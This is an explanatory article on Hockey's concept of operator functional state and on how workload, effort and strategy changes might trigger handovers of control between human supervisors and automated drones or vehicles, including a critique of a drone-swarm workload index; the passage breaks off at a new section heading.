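# Operator Functional State as a trigger for handing control between human operators and autonomous systems

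## Supervising automation and the question of when control should move

Operator functional state (OFS) is the psychologist Robert Hockey's human-factors term for a person's current capacity to perform a task effectively. Interest in it has grown because more jobs now consist of watching machines that mostly run themselves. A system that could estimate the operator's state in real time might act before the operator fails, by simplifying a display, taking over a task, or handing a task back to someone who has had too little to do. Researchers disagree about whether such an estimate should trigger these changes or whether something simpler would work better.

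US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, treats this as a legal rather than a technical limit, but one that reflects how much attention direct control takes. The American defence research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones also needed at least one operator each. In its CODE programme, a single mission commander instead supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. No one can choose routes, avoid collisions, assign objectives and repair radio links for a group of aircraft one command at a time. The commander therefore sets goals and limits, authorises certain actions and deals with exceptions, while the aircraft fly themselves.

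In supervisory control, a person monitors and directs automated systems and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the model in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea machines. In it, as Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues recount in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), the human controls a physical process through an intermediary computer. According to the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the supervisor sets the goals of the whole system, watches whether it is running normally, diagnoses difficulties and intervenes. Pilots have worked this way for decades. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes the same shift among drivers and firefighters, from carrying out a single task to monitoring one or more automated ones.

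### Overload, underload and losing track

Supervising automation can keep an operator very busy. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, put people in charge of an aerial drone and a ground robot in a simulated reconnaissance mission of about five minutes. Participants had six seconds to identify each target the drone found before it vanished from the screen. The robot stopped seven times and stayed where it was until the participant chose to continue or reroute. Radio messages came in throughout, and participants had five seconds to acknowledge their own call sign. They also had to notice when icons moved on a map, and without automated help they caught only 22.6% of those moves.

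Mental workload is the relation between what a task demands and what the operator can supply, so it can rise when the task gets harder or the operator's capacity shrinks. De Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that fatigue and long spells in extreme conditions reduce capacity, while skill and training raise it over the long run. The same number of drones may suit a rested expert but overload a tired one.

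Underload, the opposite condition, can also harm performance. When the automation works well, the supervisor has little to do, and attention slips. Afergan (2014), who used a drone simulator to test ways of adjusting a task's difficulty, notes that drone operators experience periods of boredom and high workload, and that both lead to delays and poorer performance. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a study of people supervising ground and aerial vehicles, describes long stretches of routine monitoring in which operators disengage, followed by a rare hazard that suddenly demands intense effort. An operator's average workload over a shift could look comfortable despite these extremes.

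A disengaged operator loses situation awareness, which covers perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. People who work with automation tend to be slower to detect that something has gone wrong and slower to understand it once they have. The National Academies call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether people detect problems less well when they monitor a system than when they control it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed these experiments for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. In 1981 Wickens and Kessel had people watch a tracking task for a sudden change in how the controlled system behaved. Participants who only watched were slower to spot the change than those who also steered, probably because steering gave people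 a better feel for the system. A later simulation of an industrial process also favoured active operators, but the comparison was unfair because the passive group had to watch a nature film and answer questions about it. In a third experiment, however, participants sorted customers into queues and caught wrong assignments better when they believed a computer was doing the sorting. This design was also flawed, because the "computer" replayed each participant's earlier choices and so showed them the same difficult cases again. The reviewers concluded that the monitoring deficit might be confined to continuous tracking tasks.

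Later work has made the problem look less inevitable but has not solved it. In his part of the 2013 article by Hancock and colleagues, Christopher Wickens describes the usual trade-off, in which more automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens the human response when the automation fails. He also cites a 2010 meta-analysis he co-wrote, in which greater automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failure. Clear displays and training for unexpected events may explain some of the difference. Designers still face what the engineer Mica Endsley named the automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

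### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the division of tasks between person and machine. For a long time, designers decided it once, during design. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which designers could use to assign each task. This kind of allocation is static. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, gives the autopilot as an example. The pilot can switch it on or off, but its share of the work does not change with the pilot's workload or the state of the flight.

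A static allocation suits only the conditions its designers had in mind, whereas a dynamic allocation can change during the work. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, writes that dynamic allocation changes the question from "who does what" to "who does what under what conditions".

Dividing a task into parts makes it easier to decide which of them should move between operator and machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a widely used scheme with four functions that a machine can perform: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For a drone, filming the ground is gathering information, classifying a shape as an enemy vehicle is analysis, choosing to send the aircraft for a closer look is a decision, and flying there is the action. A designer can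 automate one of these functions heavily and leave another to the operator. In the 2009 reconnaissance experiment, the automated aid only identified the drone's targets, so participants still had to direct the robot and answer the radio.

The degree of automation can also vary. In de Greef and Arciszewski's naval command system, the machine always forms its own assessment of each nearby ship or aircraft, alongside the operator's. At the lowest of four settings, the operator can look up this assessment as advice. At the second, the machine alerts the operator when the two assessments differ. At the third, it acts on its own assessment but announces the action so that the operator can stop it. At the highest, it takes over the task entirely. Handing more of the ships and aircraft to the machine lowers the operator's workload, and handing some back raises it.

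In adaptable automation, the operator starts any change in how work is divided between them and the system. For example, a pilot might choose more automation for a difficult phase of flight. In adaptive automation, the system starts the change. It might take on more work when its measurements indicate high workload, and return some when workload is low to keep the pilot engaged. Johnson (2025) describes who can change the allocation, and when, as a central design choice.

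Each arrangement has a drawback. Adaptable automation gives the operator one more thing to do, and de Greef and Arciszewski expect that an already overloaded operator would very likely neglect it. Adaptive automation spares the operator that task, but the division of tasks may then shift for reasons the operator cannot see. The 1992 review by Parasuraman and colleagues describes one mixed design, "consent automation", in which the machine displays its next action and waits for the pilot to approve it. This keeps the pilot in charge but gives the pilot another decision to make.

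### Handover in two directions

A handover transfers control of a task from person to machine or from machine to person, and a working system needs to support both directions. Discussions of automated driving tend to focus on returning control to the driver, while much of the research on adaptive automation is about relieving an overloaded operator.

When control passes to the machine, the operator gains time but begins to lose track of the task. Glenn Wilson, a psychologist who worked on operator monitoring for the US Air Force, warns in the article by Hancock and colleagues that mistimed aid may also interfere with operators and demand more of their attention. An operator who does not notice the handover may keep working on a task the machine has already taken over. Vogl and colleagues therefore call for clear signals of when and why control is moving.

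A person who is handed control may not be ready to take it. In a car with conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the car drives itself but the driver must be able to take over. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) notes that some drivers trust the automation too much and stop paying attention, and that take-over requests then fail to make them safer. One remedy it suggests is to warn such drivers earlier. Lack of practice adds to the danger. In describing the "ironies of automation" in 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that advanced automation leaves people with the most crucial part of the work but fewer of the manual skills needed to do it.

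These risks are linked because an overloaded operator may later have to resume any task the machine takes over, with a poorer picture of the situation than before. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore want the automation to do less when things become quiet, so that the operator's workload stays within a suitable range. This requires a rule for ending help as well as one for starting it. The 2009 experiment had only a starting rule, so the target-recognition aid, once on, stayed on until the mission ended.

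### What could set off a change

A trigger is the measured condition that starts a change in the system's behaviour, and the change itself is the countermeasure. Parasuraman and colleagues reviewed four ways of triggering adaptive automation in 1992 and suggested combining them. The literature has since settled on five types:

- Critical events. The system responds to something that designers specified in advance, such as an unidentified aircraft coming within a set distance of a ship, however well or badly the operator is coping.
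- Operator performance. The system responds when results fall below a threshold. In the 2009 experiment the aid came on if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.
- Operator physiology. The system responds to signals from the brain, heart or eyes, which are available even when the operator is only watching and there is little performance to score.
- Models of the operator. Software predicts workload or intentions from the tasks at hand and the operator's pattern of activity, and its predictions are only as good as the theory behind them.
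- Hybrids. The system combines two or more of these, so that one source can correct the errors of another.

The boundaries between the five types of trigger are not sharp. Research on driving, for example, estimates a driver's load from traffic and the demands of the road. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) contrasts this approach with triggers based on brain activity or heart rate, because estimating load this way takes no measurements from the operator. A request from the operator falls outside the five types, since it makes the system adaptable rather than adaptive, but it is an alternative way to decide when control should move.

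The debate includes four views on what should trigger a transfer of control. The first is that a system should assess performance, mental effort and adaptive behaviour together. Adaptive behaviour means changes of strategy, such as dropping secondary tasks, by which an operator trades performance against effort. Rauffet takes this view, arguing that experienced operators can maintain their main results for a while before they fail. The second view relies chiefly on physiological signals. The third rejects those signals in favour of performance, events or the operator's own decision. The fourth, and most cautious, is that an estimate of the operator's state should move control only after tests have shown that it predicts harm.

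Views differ first on reliability. An estimate that works for one person in a laboratory may not work for someone else, on another day or in real operations, and this matters far more for a trigger based on physiology than for a button the operator presses. Views also differ on what should change, since a system might present different information or make its own workings easier to follow without changing the division of tasks. A third disagreement is about benefit, because help triggered by the operator's state has to work better than help that is triggered on some other basis or always on. The last is about who has authority over the controls and the measurements. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of teams of people and drone swarms, warns that data collected to support operators can end up being used in decisions about their promotion or fitness for duty.

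## Hockey's concept of operator functional state

Hockey defined OFS as "the variable capacity of the operator for effective task performance". Under his definition, this capacity responds to the demands of the task and the surroundings, and is limited by the mental and bodily processes that control and energise behaviour.

The word "variable" distinguishes OFS from talent and training, which change slowly. A qualified pilot may have plenty of capacity at 10 a.m. and very little at 4 a.m. the next day. "Capacity" means what the operator could do, which can be more than the task currently requires. Capacity is also specific to a task, so an air traffic controller who is too tired for heavy traffic might still cope with a quiet sector. Some limits on capacity concern control, such as how many things a person can keep in mind and which of them get attention. Others concern energy, such as how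 alert the person is and how much effort they can still make.

Observers cannot see an operator's capacity directly, so they must infer from performance and physical responses how the operator would cope if the task became harder. Researchers often reduce this judgment to a few categories. Rauffet gives the pairs "capable" and "incapable", and "low risk" and "very risky".

### Where the definition comes from

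It is unclear where Hockey first published this wording. Rauffet credits it to a work from 2001, but his reference list includes only one paper by Hockey, from 1997. *WAUC* (Albuquerque, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), which presents a dataset on mental workload, quotes the same words and also credits Hockey. Other researchers date the concept to 2003, when Hockey and two co-editors published *The assessment and prediction of human performance degradation in complex tasks*. The book collects the proceedings of a NATO workshop on OFS held at Il Ciocco, Italy, in April 2002, so the term was in use by then. Hockey returned to the subject in *Operator functional state* (2005), a chapter on predicting breakdowns in human performance.

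Other papers attribute different definitions to Hockey. Albuquerque and colleagues cite him for defining OFS as the set of processes that mediate performance under stress and high workload. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* (2021), an eye-movement study, quotes Hockey and colleagues as defining it as the relationship between a person's performance and their background state. The capacity definition is the easiest to turn into a trigger because a system can compare a capacity with a threshold, while a set of processes or a relationship has no obvious high or low end.

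### Compensatory control

Hockey's 1997 paper explains how people use what he called compensatory control to keep performing under stress and high workload. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* (2022), a review of stress research, describes two levels of control in his model. When a task is familiar and conditions are easy, an automatic level maintains performance with little effort. An "effort monitor" detects when demands exceed what the automatic level can handle and activates a higher, supervisory level. The supervisory level may then mobilise mental effort, the mental resources a person devotes to the task. Effort is limited, so it protects performance only for a while.

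Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, describe this regulation in more detail. They worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and wrote for the Royal Netherlands Navy. Their model combines a later model of Hockey's with another group's account of how people process information. The operator's behaviour follows a loop:

1. The operator has a goal, which is the level of performance they want to reach, and compares it with the performance they perceive.
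2. If performance falls short, the operator has to process information more intensively.
3. More intensive processing requires a suitable mental and bodily state. The operator's actual state may not be good enough, for example just after waking or after ten hours of hard work.
4. The operator can make up the difference by investing more effort.
5. Alternatively, the operator can lower the goal by working more slowly, accepting more errors or skipping less relevant tasks. The work then requires less of them, and the loop settles at a lower level of performance.

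Veltman and Jansen compare this with a car's cruise control, which measures the actual speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the engine's power. The comparison comes from perceptual control theory, in which people act mainly to bring what they perceive into line with their goals, rather than just reacting to incoming information. One control loop can also set the goal for another. An operator who wants to do well on a demanding task needs more blood flow to the brain, so the body adopts a higher target for blood pressure and may raise the heart rate to reach it. Unlike a cruise control, an operator can also decide that the goal itself is too high.

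Whether operators try harder or lower their goals depends partly on what is at stake. Veltman and Jansen note that errors are unacceptable in a war or an examination but matter much less in ordinary training, so the same task can produce different states in the same person. The task also competes with other goals, such as resting or having a conversation. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024), which builds on Hockey's model, describes this trade-off as people putting the task ahead of physical comfort and good mood.

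### Why performance can look normal until it collapses

In this model, the operator varies effort to keep performance steady. Similarly, a boiler burns more fuel on a colder day to keep a room at the same temperature, so someone who looks only at the thermometer cannot tell that the boiler is close to its limit.

Veltman and Jansen divide the relation between task demands and performance into four ranges:

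- Low workload. The task is easy, but performance can still drop considerably if attention slips.
- Normal workload. The operator deals with the system regularly and has no difficulty performing well.
- High workload. Performance stays high only because the operator makes an additional effort, which leads to fatigue and a longer recovery after work.
- Overload. The operator can no longer reach an acceptable level, whatever effort they make.

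Scores may look the same under normal and high workload. The difference is in what they cost the operator.

The same model helps explain why the eventual drop can be steep. Veltman and Jansen expect overloaded operators to stop making the extra effort once it no longer helps. Performance then falls by the full amount that effort was contributing, rather than only by the small amount by which demand exceeded capacity. The experienced operators Rauffet describes score only slightly worse before this happens, so a system that waits for a clear fall may have too little time to react.

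### Two operators with the same score

Suppose two operators each supervise a group of drones and must deal with 75 events an hour. Both deal with all 75. The figures in the table are invented, and Hockey's model does not use units like these, but they show how operators with equal scores can have different reserves.

| Events per hour | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Handled with little effort | 70 | 50 |
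| Most that extra effort can add | 30 | 30 |
| Total capacity | 100 | 80 |
| Currently handled through extra effort | 5 | 25 |
| Reserve | 25 | 5 |

If demand rises to 85 events an hour, A still handles all of them. B can handle 80, or 94%, with maximum effort. If B sees that this effort is not enough and stops making it, the number falls to 50, or 59%. In that case, a rise in demand of about 13% has cut B's success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

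B can also fail when the task stays the same. If two hours of work tire both operators, so that extra effort adds only 20 events an hour, A's capacity falls to 90 and B's to 70. B can then no longer handle the original 75.

B might avoid both failures by lowering the goal. If 15 of the 75 events are routine radio checks, B can ignore them and concentrate on the 60 that matter most. This takes only ten events' worth of extra effort, and B's score on the main task stays perfect. Anyone who measured only that score would still see no difference between the two operators.

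*Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* (2022), a drone-swarm study, would place B in a transitional state. It defines operators as functional when they can be effective with reasonable mental effort, and non-functional when they are overloaded or underloaded. Transitional operators still perform well, but with effort close to their limit, which they usually cannot sustain for long. When a system decides who should supervise an extra drone, whether an operator is functional or transitional matters more than their current score.

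Spare capacity is a less reliable measure when the operator is underloaded. An operator with almost nothing to do has a large calculated reserve, but may not be alert enough to use it when something happens. A system that measured only spare capacity could therefore hand control in a sudden emergency to an operator who was barely paying attention.

### Earlier signs of strain

If operators protect the main task first, strain should show elsewhere, such as in rising effort, before it shows in that task. Szalma and Teo (2012) describe a related model in which comfort declines at lower levels of stress than performance does. People begin to report more stress and workload, their bodies become more aroused and release stress hormones, and they make a compensatory effort. The model predicts the order of these changes but not how many minutes of warning they would give, which designers would need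 to know to build a working trigger.

Neglect of secondary tasks is another sign. Hockey called such losses "latent decrements" because they occur outside the main task and are easy to overlook. One example, from the review of military stress research, is attention narrowing so far that peripheral tasks suffer. According to the same review, changes in mood and breakdowns in teamwork may also be latent decrements. For example, a crew could complete its mission even though its members had stopped passing information to one another.

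Operators may also switch to strategies that take less effort. Rauffet describes Jean-Claude Sperandio's work on air traffic controllers, who concentrated on safety when there were many aircraft and stopped taking account of fuel economy or transit time. This is a sensible way to handle heavy traffic, and the change would not appear in a safety record. But a controller who has given up these lesser aims has fewer left to sacrifice if traffic increases again.

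Fatigue after work comes too late to warn about the shift that caused it, but it can give warning before the next one. Two operators who achieve equal results may need very different amounts of time to recover. *The Functional States of the Participants of a Marine Arctic Expedition* (2023) presents a similar idea, though its approach to "functional state" does not rely on Hockey. It tracks people's working capacity over time to assess the mental and physical "cost" of their results.

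Each of these signs has more than one possible explanation. Effort may fall because the task has become easier, because the operator has lowered the goal or because the operator has given up. Veltman and Jansen therefore warn that making a task harder will not automatically change the body's responses. A well-trained operator may handle more information without working harder, while another may respond by skipping tasks. The same information can also require different amounts of effort. An aircraft's reported position may have no effect on the operator's state if it matches what the operator expected, but the operator has to make many extra checks if it doesn't.

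### What raises and lowers capacity

In 2004, a NATO task group reporting on OFS assessment distinguished between an operator's background, baseline and operational states. In their ordinary sense, these terms refer to a person's lasting condition, their condition when work begins and their condition during the work. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A better roster might help if operator B arrived short of sleep, but a break or a lighter task would make more sense if B started the shift as fresh as A and has since worn out.

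Many personal and environmental factors can lower an operator's capacity before or during a task. Albuquerque and colleagues list sleep loss, illness, fatigue and anxiety among the personal factors, and noise, movement and temperature among the environmental ones. Veltman and Jansen add night work, vibration and, for crews at sea, the ship's motion.

Operator state is harder to measure because the body responds to workload on different timescales. Stuiver and Mulder (2014), in *Cardiovascular state changes in simulated work environments*, separate the body's reactions to brief changes in workload, lasting perhaps 30 seconds to a minute, from changes of state that develop over as much as a couple of hours. They studied the slower changes in two experiments, each with data from about 20 students. In one, trained participants dispatched ambulances in 15-minute scenarios. In the other, participants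 drove a simulator through sections of road with busy crossings, and each section took about ten minutes. Both experiments began with five minutes of rest to provide a baseline for each person.

Blood pressure rose at first in both tasks. Over the next hour it continued to rise moderately among the dispatchers but fell almost to its resting level among the drivers. Heart rate fell in both groups. Stuiver and Mulder attribute these patterns to an initial defensive reaction combined with the baroreflex, the reflex that keeps blood pressure stable, partly by slowing the heart. They conclude that a substantial part of what they measured was the body regulating itself and not always a direct response to workload. A system that treated a falling heart rate as a sign of falling effort could therefore be wrong, particularly late in a long session.

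OFS is also hard to measure at work for practical reasons. Albuquerque and colleagues note that clinical-grade sensors take a long time to set up, become uncomfortable and may prevent people from walking about. Researchers have also developed most of their methods with people sitting still, so these methods are of little use in jobs that involve moving around, such as firefighting. To help address this, Albuquerque and colleagues used off-the-shelf sensors to record 48 people doing simulated flight tasks at low and high mental workload. The participants used a treadmill or an exercise bike at three levels of physical activity, including none.

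Asking operators how they feel needs no sensors, but answering takes their attention away from the work and may raise their workload. Asking less often interrupts them less but leaves longer gaps in which their state can change unnoticed.

### Workload, fatigue and situation awareness

Researchers do not always separate OFS from mental workload. Veltman and Jansen use "operator state" to mean only the workload a person experiences during a task. Rauffet uses workload as a first approximation to OFS, while Albuquerque and colleagues treat workload as one of several influences on OFS. The example of the two operators shows why the distinction is useful. A's workload is 75 out of 100 and B's is 75 out of 80, whereas OFS concerns only capacity, which is 100 for A and 80 for B. If a supervisor takes away half of B's drones, B's workload drops immediately, but B is still as tired as before.

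Sustained heavy demands cause fatigue, which reduces the operator's capacity and makes the remaining demands harder to meet. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State* follows an international ergonomics standard that divides workload into "stress", the constraints a task imposes, and "strain", the resulting mental burden on the operator. Strain is closer to OFS, but it describes the burden at a given moment and does not show how much more the operator could bear.

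Fatigue both reduces people's capacity and results from their effort to compensate for that reduction. Hockey's 1997 theory did not specify how stress and fatigue are related, according to *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, but he later accepted that it could also explain how people manage tasks when tired. In the motivational control theory of fatigue, feeling tired is a signal that interrupts what people are doing and makes them reconsider whether the effort is worthwhile. *Effect of the subjective intensity of fatigue and interoception on perceptual regulation* (2022), a study of sustained physical activity, uses this theory to explain why people may feel less tired when they change tasks.

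A feeling of fatigue is therefore an imperfect guide to what someone can do. A tired operator may perform well for a time if the stakes are high enough, but then need longer to recover. Someone who feels refreshed by a change of task may have recovered less than they think. Capacity can also be low without fatigue, for instance in a rested operator who is ill or working in extreme heat.

Situation awareness also differs from operator functional state, because it concerns what operators know about the situation rather than what they are able to do. A rested operator returning from a break may have ample capacity but not know that a drone has changed course, while an operator close to exhaustion may still know exactly where every aircraft is. Both can decline together, since an operator with little spare capacity may stop checking the displays.

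Measures of effort can miss a failure of awareness. In Veltman and Jansen's model, effort rises when new information conflicts with the operator's picture of the situation. An operator whose picture is wrong, but who has seen nothing to contradict it, has no reason to try harder. Their heart rate could look normal even if the aircraft they are supervising is not where they think it is.

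## The case for combining performance, effort and adaptive behaviour

In the earlier example, operator B had a perfect score but almost no reserve. B's heart rate might indicate strain but not its cause, and the skipped radio checks could reflect either trouble or good judgment. Rauffet, Alexandre Kostenko and their colleagues argue that no single measure shows whether an operator can continue. They want a system to assess the operator's performance together with the mental effort it takes and any changes in strategy the operator has made to keep going.

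### What each measure adds and what it misses

Performance is the measure closest to the purpose of the work, and a system can often calculate it from its own records without attaching sensors to the operator. Its main weakness is that it declines late, because experienced operators work to maintain their results. Poor results may also come from either too much work or too little, which call for opposite remedies. In some jobs, there is hardly any performance to measure. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, point out that airline pilots make few manual inputs during cruise flight, so monitoring only their handling of the aircraft would provide little information.

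Mental effort should give an earlier warning, because in the Brittany group's model a rise in demand affects the operator's body before it affects performance. But it is easier to detect a change from bodily signals than to identify its cause. Fatigue, concentration and high workload can all produce similar readings from the heart, skin and pupils, according to *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*. Skin conductance also rises quickly but falls slowly, so it may still indicate strain after the cause has gone.

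Brain signals have the same problem. Hamann and Carstengerdes ran two flight-simulator experiments with the same equipment and the same memory task. In one, 35 people worked for about 45 minutes at four levels of difficulty. In the other, participants worked for 90 minutes at a single moderate level so that they grew tired. Electrical activity at the front of the brain increased in both experiments. When the researchers added near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen, they could distinguish the four workload levels but still could not reliably separate workload from fatigue.

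Studies associate high workload with a fall in alpha waves towards the back of the head, and fatigue with a rise. Hamann and Carstengerdes warn that these changes could cancel out in a pilot who is both overloaded and tired, so a system monitoring alpha waves would not step in to help.

Adaptive behaviour can explain how a performance score has stayed steady, because it shows what the operator has stopped doing. A drone system can track this behaviour through mouse clicks and the time the operator spends on each item, but only if it has a description of how the operator is supposed to work. A change of strategy also does not show how hard the operator is working or whether the change was wise.

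The group adds the demands of the task to these three measures, since the same effort means different things in a quiet period and a busy one. *A dynamic closed-looped and multidimensional model for Mental Workload evaluation* (Kostenko, Rauffet and colleagues, 2016) bases its model on an established multidimensional account of workload and French research on how workers regulate their own activity. Task demands and changes of strategy help explain why workload rises or falls, while performance and bodily responses are its effects.

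### Four regulation loops

The group calls an operator's change of strategy a regulation. In its model, operators compare what the task demands, how they are working and what results they are getting, and adjust when two of these do not match. This gives four loops:

- **Performance.** Results fall short of the objectives, so the operator adopts more effective strategies. A drone operator who is neutralising too few vehicles might start inspecting them sooner.
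- **Compliance.** The operator is not working in the prescribed way and returns to it, for example by reading messages that had been left to pile up.
- **Priority.** Demands are high and the current way of working takes too much effort, so the operator concentrates on some tasks and neglects others. Sperandio's air traffic controllers did this when they stopped considering fuel economy.
- **Cost.** Results are good but take more effort than they need to, so the operator finds an easier way to achieve them.

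In the performance and compliance loops, operators increase their effort to improve the work, while in the priority and cost loops they reduce it. A system that can distinguish these loops can detect what kind of adjustment an operator has made, not only that their behaviour has changed. An operator who has just dropped three tasks because demand surged may need help, but one who has found an easier method probably does not.

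### Detecting the loops from behaviour

No sensor can observe these comparisons in the operator's mind. Rauffet instead infers them from how many prescribed strategies the operator is following. Each type of task has one prescribed strategy, however many vehicles or messages are waiting. The method uses four quantities:

- *A* is 1 when a task is active, meaning that at least one item needs attention, and 0 when it is not.
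- *O* is 1 when the operator has dealt with the latest item as prescribed and within the time allowed, and 0 after a failure to do so.
- *NPS* is the number of prescribed strategies that currently apply, which is the sum of *A* over all tasks.
- *CPS* is the number of these strategies that the operator is following.

The printed formula for the last quantity does not match its definition. It gives *CPS* as the sum of (*A* − *O*), or the number of active tasks minus the number achieved. This counts the tasks the operator has *not* achieved. Someone who followed all four of four strategies would score zero. The formula would work if *O* were 1 for a missed task, but the thesis defines it the other way round. A consistent version that keeps the thesis's definitions is:

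*CPS* = sum of (*A* × *O*)

A task then counts only if it is both active and achieved. With this correction, the decision tree works as follows:

1. If *CPS* has not changed since the previous step, there is no regulation.
2. If *CPS* has risen, the operator is putting performance first. This is the performance loop if overall performance is below an acceptable threshold. It is the compliance loop if *CPS* fell at the previous step, because the operator is now making up for a lapse.
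3. If *CPS* has fallen, the operator is saving effort. The type of loop depends on whether *NPS* rose at the previous step.

The labels in the third step also seem to be swapped. The printed tree assigns a fall in *CPS* to the cost loop if the number of active tasks has just risen, and to the priority loop if it has not. But the thesis defines setting priorities as a response to high demand, and cost-saving as a response to good results that take too much effort. The example below therefore uses "priority" for a fall that follows a rise in demand and "cost" for any other fall.

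Suppose a drone operator has up to six types of task and acceptable performance is 70% (both figures are invented). A newly active task counts as unachieved until the operator completes one of its items in time.

| Step | Active tasks (*NPS*) | Strategies followed (*CPS*) | Performance | Regulation detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 90% | Starting point |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 90% | None |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 85% | Priority |
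| 4 | 6 | 4 | 85% | Compliance |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 80% | Cost |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 60% | None |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 60% | Performance |

Two tasks become active at step 2, and the operator responds at step 3 by dropping one of the original four, then resumes it at step 4. The drop at step 5 follows no new rise in demand, so it counts as saving effort. Performance then falls below the threshold, and at step 7 the operator uses two more strategies to recover.

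The printed formula would give 0, 2 and 3 for the first three steps. It would indicate a regulation at step 2, when the operator had changed nothing, and would count a dropped task as an improvement at step 3.

Even the corrected version can misclassify a change in the task as a change in the operator. If one of the five tasks followed at step 7 ended because no vehicles were left to inspect, *CPS* would fall from 5 to 4 and the tree would record a cost regulation. Comparing only the tasks active at both steps would avoid this.

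### Testing the loops with a drone swarm

The group tested its approach on a simulator called SUSIE, in which one person supervises a swarm of drones searching an area for hostile vehicles. The 22 participants were all men aged 22 to 30 with the same scientific degree and experience of video games. Nobody did this job professionally yet, so Rauffet treats the participants as plausible future operators. They received ten minutes of instruction and twenty minutes of practice.

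The test lasted 20 minutes, with ten minutes at low and ten at high difficulty. New vehicles and messages appeared more often in the difficult part. About half of the participants did the easy part first, which reduced the influence of practice on the comparison. Participants had to neutralise 25 vehicles and, within two minutes of each message, draw a search zone on the map. The system checked every second whether they were following the prescribed strategies for six tasks. An eye tracker measured their pupils and a chest belt recorded their heartbeats. Every 90 seconds, they were asked on screen to rate their workload from one to five.

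Participants used the performance, compliance and priority loops more often in the difficult half. The researchers then analysed this half alone to hold difficulty constant. Performance rose with the performance loop and fell with the priority loop, as the model would predict. But part of the rise may have a simpler explanation, because the tree tests for a performance loop only when results are already poor and have room to recover. The compliance and cost loops had no significant effect on performance.

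None of the four loops was associated with a significant change in the physiological measures. This is a problem for the idea that regulations trade performance against effort, since two of the loops should have made the work easier. The participants may have saved too little effort for the sensors to detect, or the coding may not have captured what they were doing. The mismatch in the decision tree also adds some doubt, because if the analysis followed the printed labels, the loop it reports as "priority" is the one the definitions call "cost".

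The researchers kept only the measures that responded to task difficulty. They discarded heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), which did not respond, along with the cost loop. This left pupil diameter as the only physiological measure. Pupils also react to light, which the researchers held constant in the laboratory.

### From four inputs to a five-level index

The group combined the remaining measures using fuzzy logic followed by a Bayesian network. Fuzzy logic converts a continuous measurement into categories without sharp boundaries. For example, a pupil size can be classed as 60% "medium" and 40% "high", and these proportions shift gradually as the pupil widens, whereas with an ordinary cut-off a tiny change could move an operator from "medium" to "high".

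A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables that show how likely one thing is, given others. The group's network first forms four indicators, for task constraints, behaviour, performance and physiology, then merges them into a workload index. The index has five levels to match the five-point scale on which participants rated themselves. The group also wanted more than a simple division into "functional" and "non-functional", which would leave little chance to act before the operator had failed.

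A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the two methods fit together. Suppose that, given the other three indicators, the table puts the probability of workload level 4 at 20% for a medium pupil and 70% for a high one. If the network treats the fuzzy proportions as probabilities, the pupil described above gives:

(0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.40

The probability of level 4 is therefore 40%. In a quiet period the table might give much lower figures for the same pupil size, which is how the network takes context into account. It can also combine conflicting measures. Good performance would normally suggest manageable workload, but with wide pupils and neglected tasks it could still produce a high level.

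### What the correlation of 0.534 validates

The researchers compared the index with participants' own ratings at the moments when the question appeared. The rank correlation was 0.534, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank every moment in the same order. The index tended to be higher when participants felt busier. The relationship was moderate, and the two measures disagreed at many moments, but it is reasonable evidence that the index measures something related to the workload people experience.

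The comparison is weaker evidence that the index would work for other people. The group based the network's probability tables on data from this same experiment, so the comparison tested the index only on people whose data had helped build it.

The correlation also does not show that combining measures was worthwhile. Task constraints are one of the four inputs, and the experimenters made one half of the test much busier than the other. An index that tracked only the number of vehicles and messages would probably have agreed with the ratings too. The group later used a 25-minute scenario on the same simulator to train machine-learning classifiers, and measured its difficulty using only the number of targets, the number of messages and how widely the targets were spread. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State* reports a correlation of 0.711 between this measure and participants'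 ratings of task difficulty. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the scenarios and the rating questions differed. Still, the case for the combined index would be much stronger if it had predicted the same ratings better than task constraints alone.

The correlation also does not validate the index as a measure of operator functional state. Participants rated their current load, not how much more they could have handled. The ratings and index values came from the same moment, so comparing them cannot show whether a high value comes before a fall in performance. Early warning was the main reason for measuring effort and behaviour. The group nevertheless used the two highest levels of the index to trigger automated aids in a later experiment.

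### Cognitive control modes

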